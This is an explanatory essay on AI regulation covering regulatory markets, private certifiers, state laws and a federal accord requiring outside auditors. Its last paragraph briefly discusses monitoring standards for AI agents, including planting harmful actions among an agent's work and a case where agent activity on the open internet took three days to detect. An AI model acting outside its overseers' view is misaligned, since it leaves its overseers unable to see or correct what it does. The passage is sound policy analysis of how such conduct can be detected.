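Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets so that elected governments can set results without having to invent the technical methods. A government would decide what AI systems must achieve and license private companies to act as regulators. Firms that develop or use AI would have to buy a licensed regulator's services, and the regulators would compete for their business.

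| | Who decides what result is acceptable? | Who chooses the methods? | What counts as a breach by the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance-based regulation** | The government | The firm | Missing the required result |
| **Management-based regulation** | Mostly the firm | The firm | Failing to plan, check or keep records |
| **Regulatory market** | The government | A licensed private regulator | Breaking the private regulator's rules, or failing to hire one |

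A government might set a maximum rate at which banks may approve fraudulent transactions. A private regulator could write software that constantly samples transactions at the banks it supervises and looks for errors by their AI systems. The government would audit the private regulator by checking whether those banks met the fraud limit. If they didn't, it could withdraw the regulator's licence.

The proposal responds to a weakness in how governments set technical standards, which they often leave to industry bodies where most of the experts work for the companies that will apply them. Hadfield and Clark think this was acceptable for steam boilers, since everyone agreed that boilers shouldn't explode. They object to letting the same kind of body decide how much unfairness or economic disruption society should accept from AI. Clark works for Anthropic, which such a system would regulate, but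 the proposal would also take some decisions away from companies like it.

The system still works only if the government can measure results. That is practical for fraud, which banks can count, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. A private regulator whose clients had caused no disaster might be excellent or just lucky. Firms would also have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and the government could stop this only if it knew which regulators were getting bad results.

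New Zealand's private building certifiers are a discouraging precedent. They also competed for work under a law that set results, and they failed to prevent the leaks. This doesn't prove that competition caused the leaks, because the councils approved faulty houses too. But a government that revoked licences for bad results would have acted years too late, because the rot took so long to appear. Since 2004, private organizations have had to seek accreditation and show that they can protect consumers. None had been accredited when Layton wrote several years later.

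A 2025 version of California's SB 813 adopted part of the idea. It would have let the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models, and it would have given developers of certified models some protection against claims for injury or property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, and the private organizations would have proposed how to reduce the risks. Hadfield and Clark's version is stricter because firms would have to take part and the government would set the results they must achieve.

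### Illinois and the White House

Recent American rules for developers of the most advanced AI mostly require procedures. The California and New York laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes further. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

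The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

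Outside auditors make it harder for a company to ignore its own safety plan. But if they check only whether the company followed the plan, a weak plan could pass every year. Neither an annual audit nor an internal safety team sets a limit on how likely a catastrophe is allowed to be.

The standards due in January could set results for the controls themselves. For example, they could require a company's monitoring to detect, within an hour, 95% of the harmful actions that testers secretly plant among an agent's normal work. The UK AI Security Institute's monitoring took three days to detect what its agents were doing on the open internet. An auditor could check compliance with such a rule without waiting for anyone to get hurt, but compliance wouldn't show that the overall risk was acceptable.
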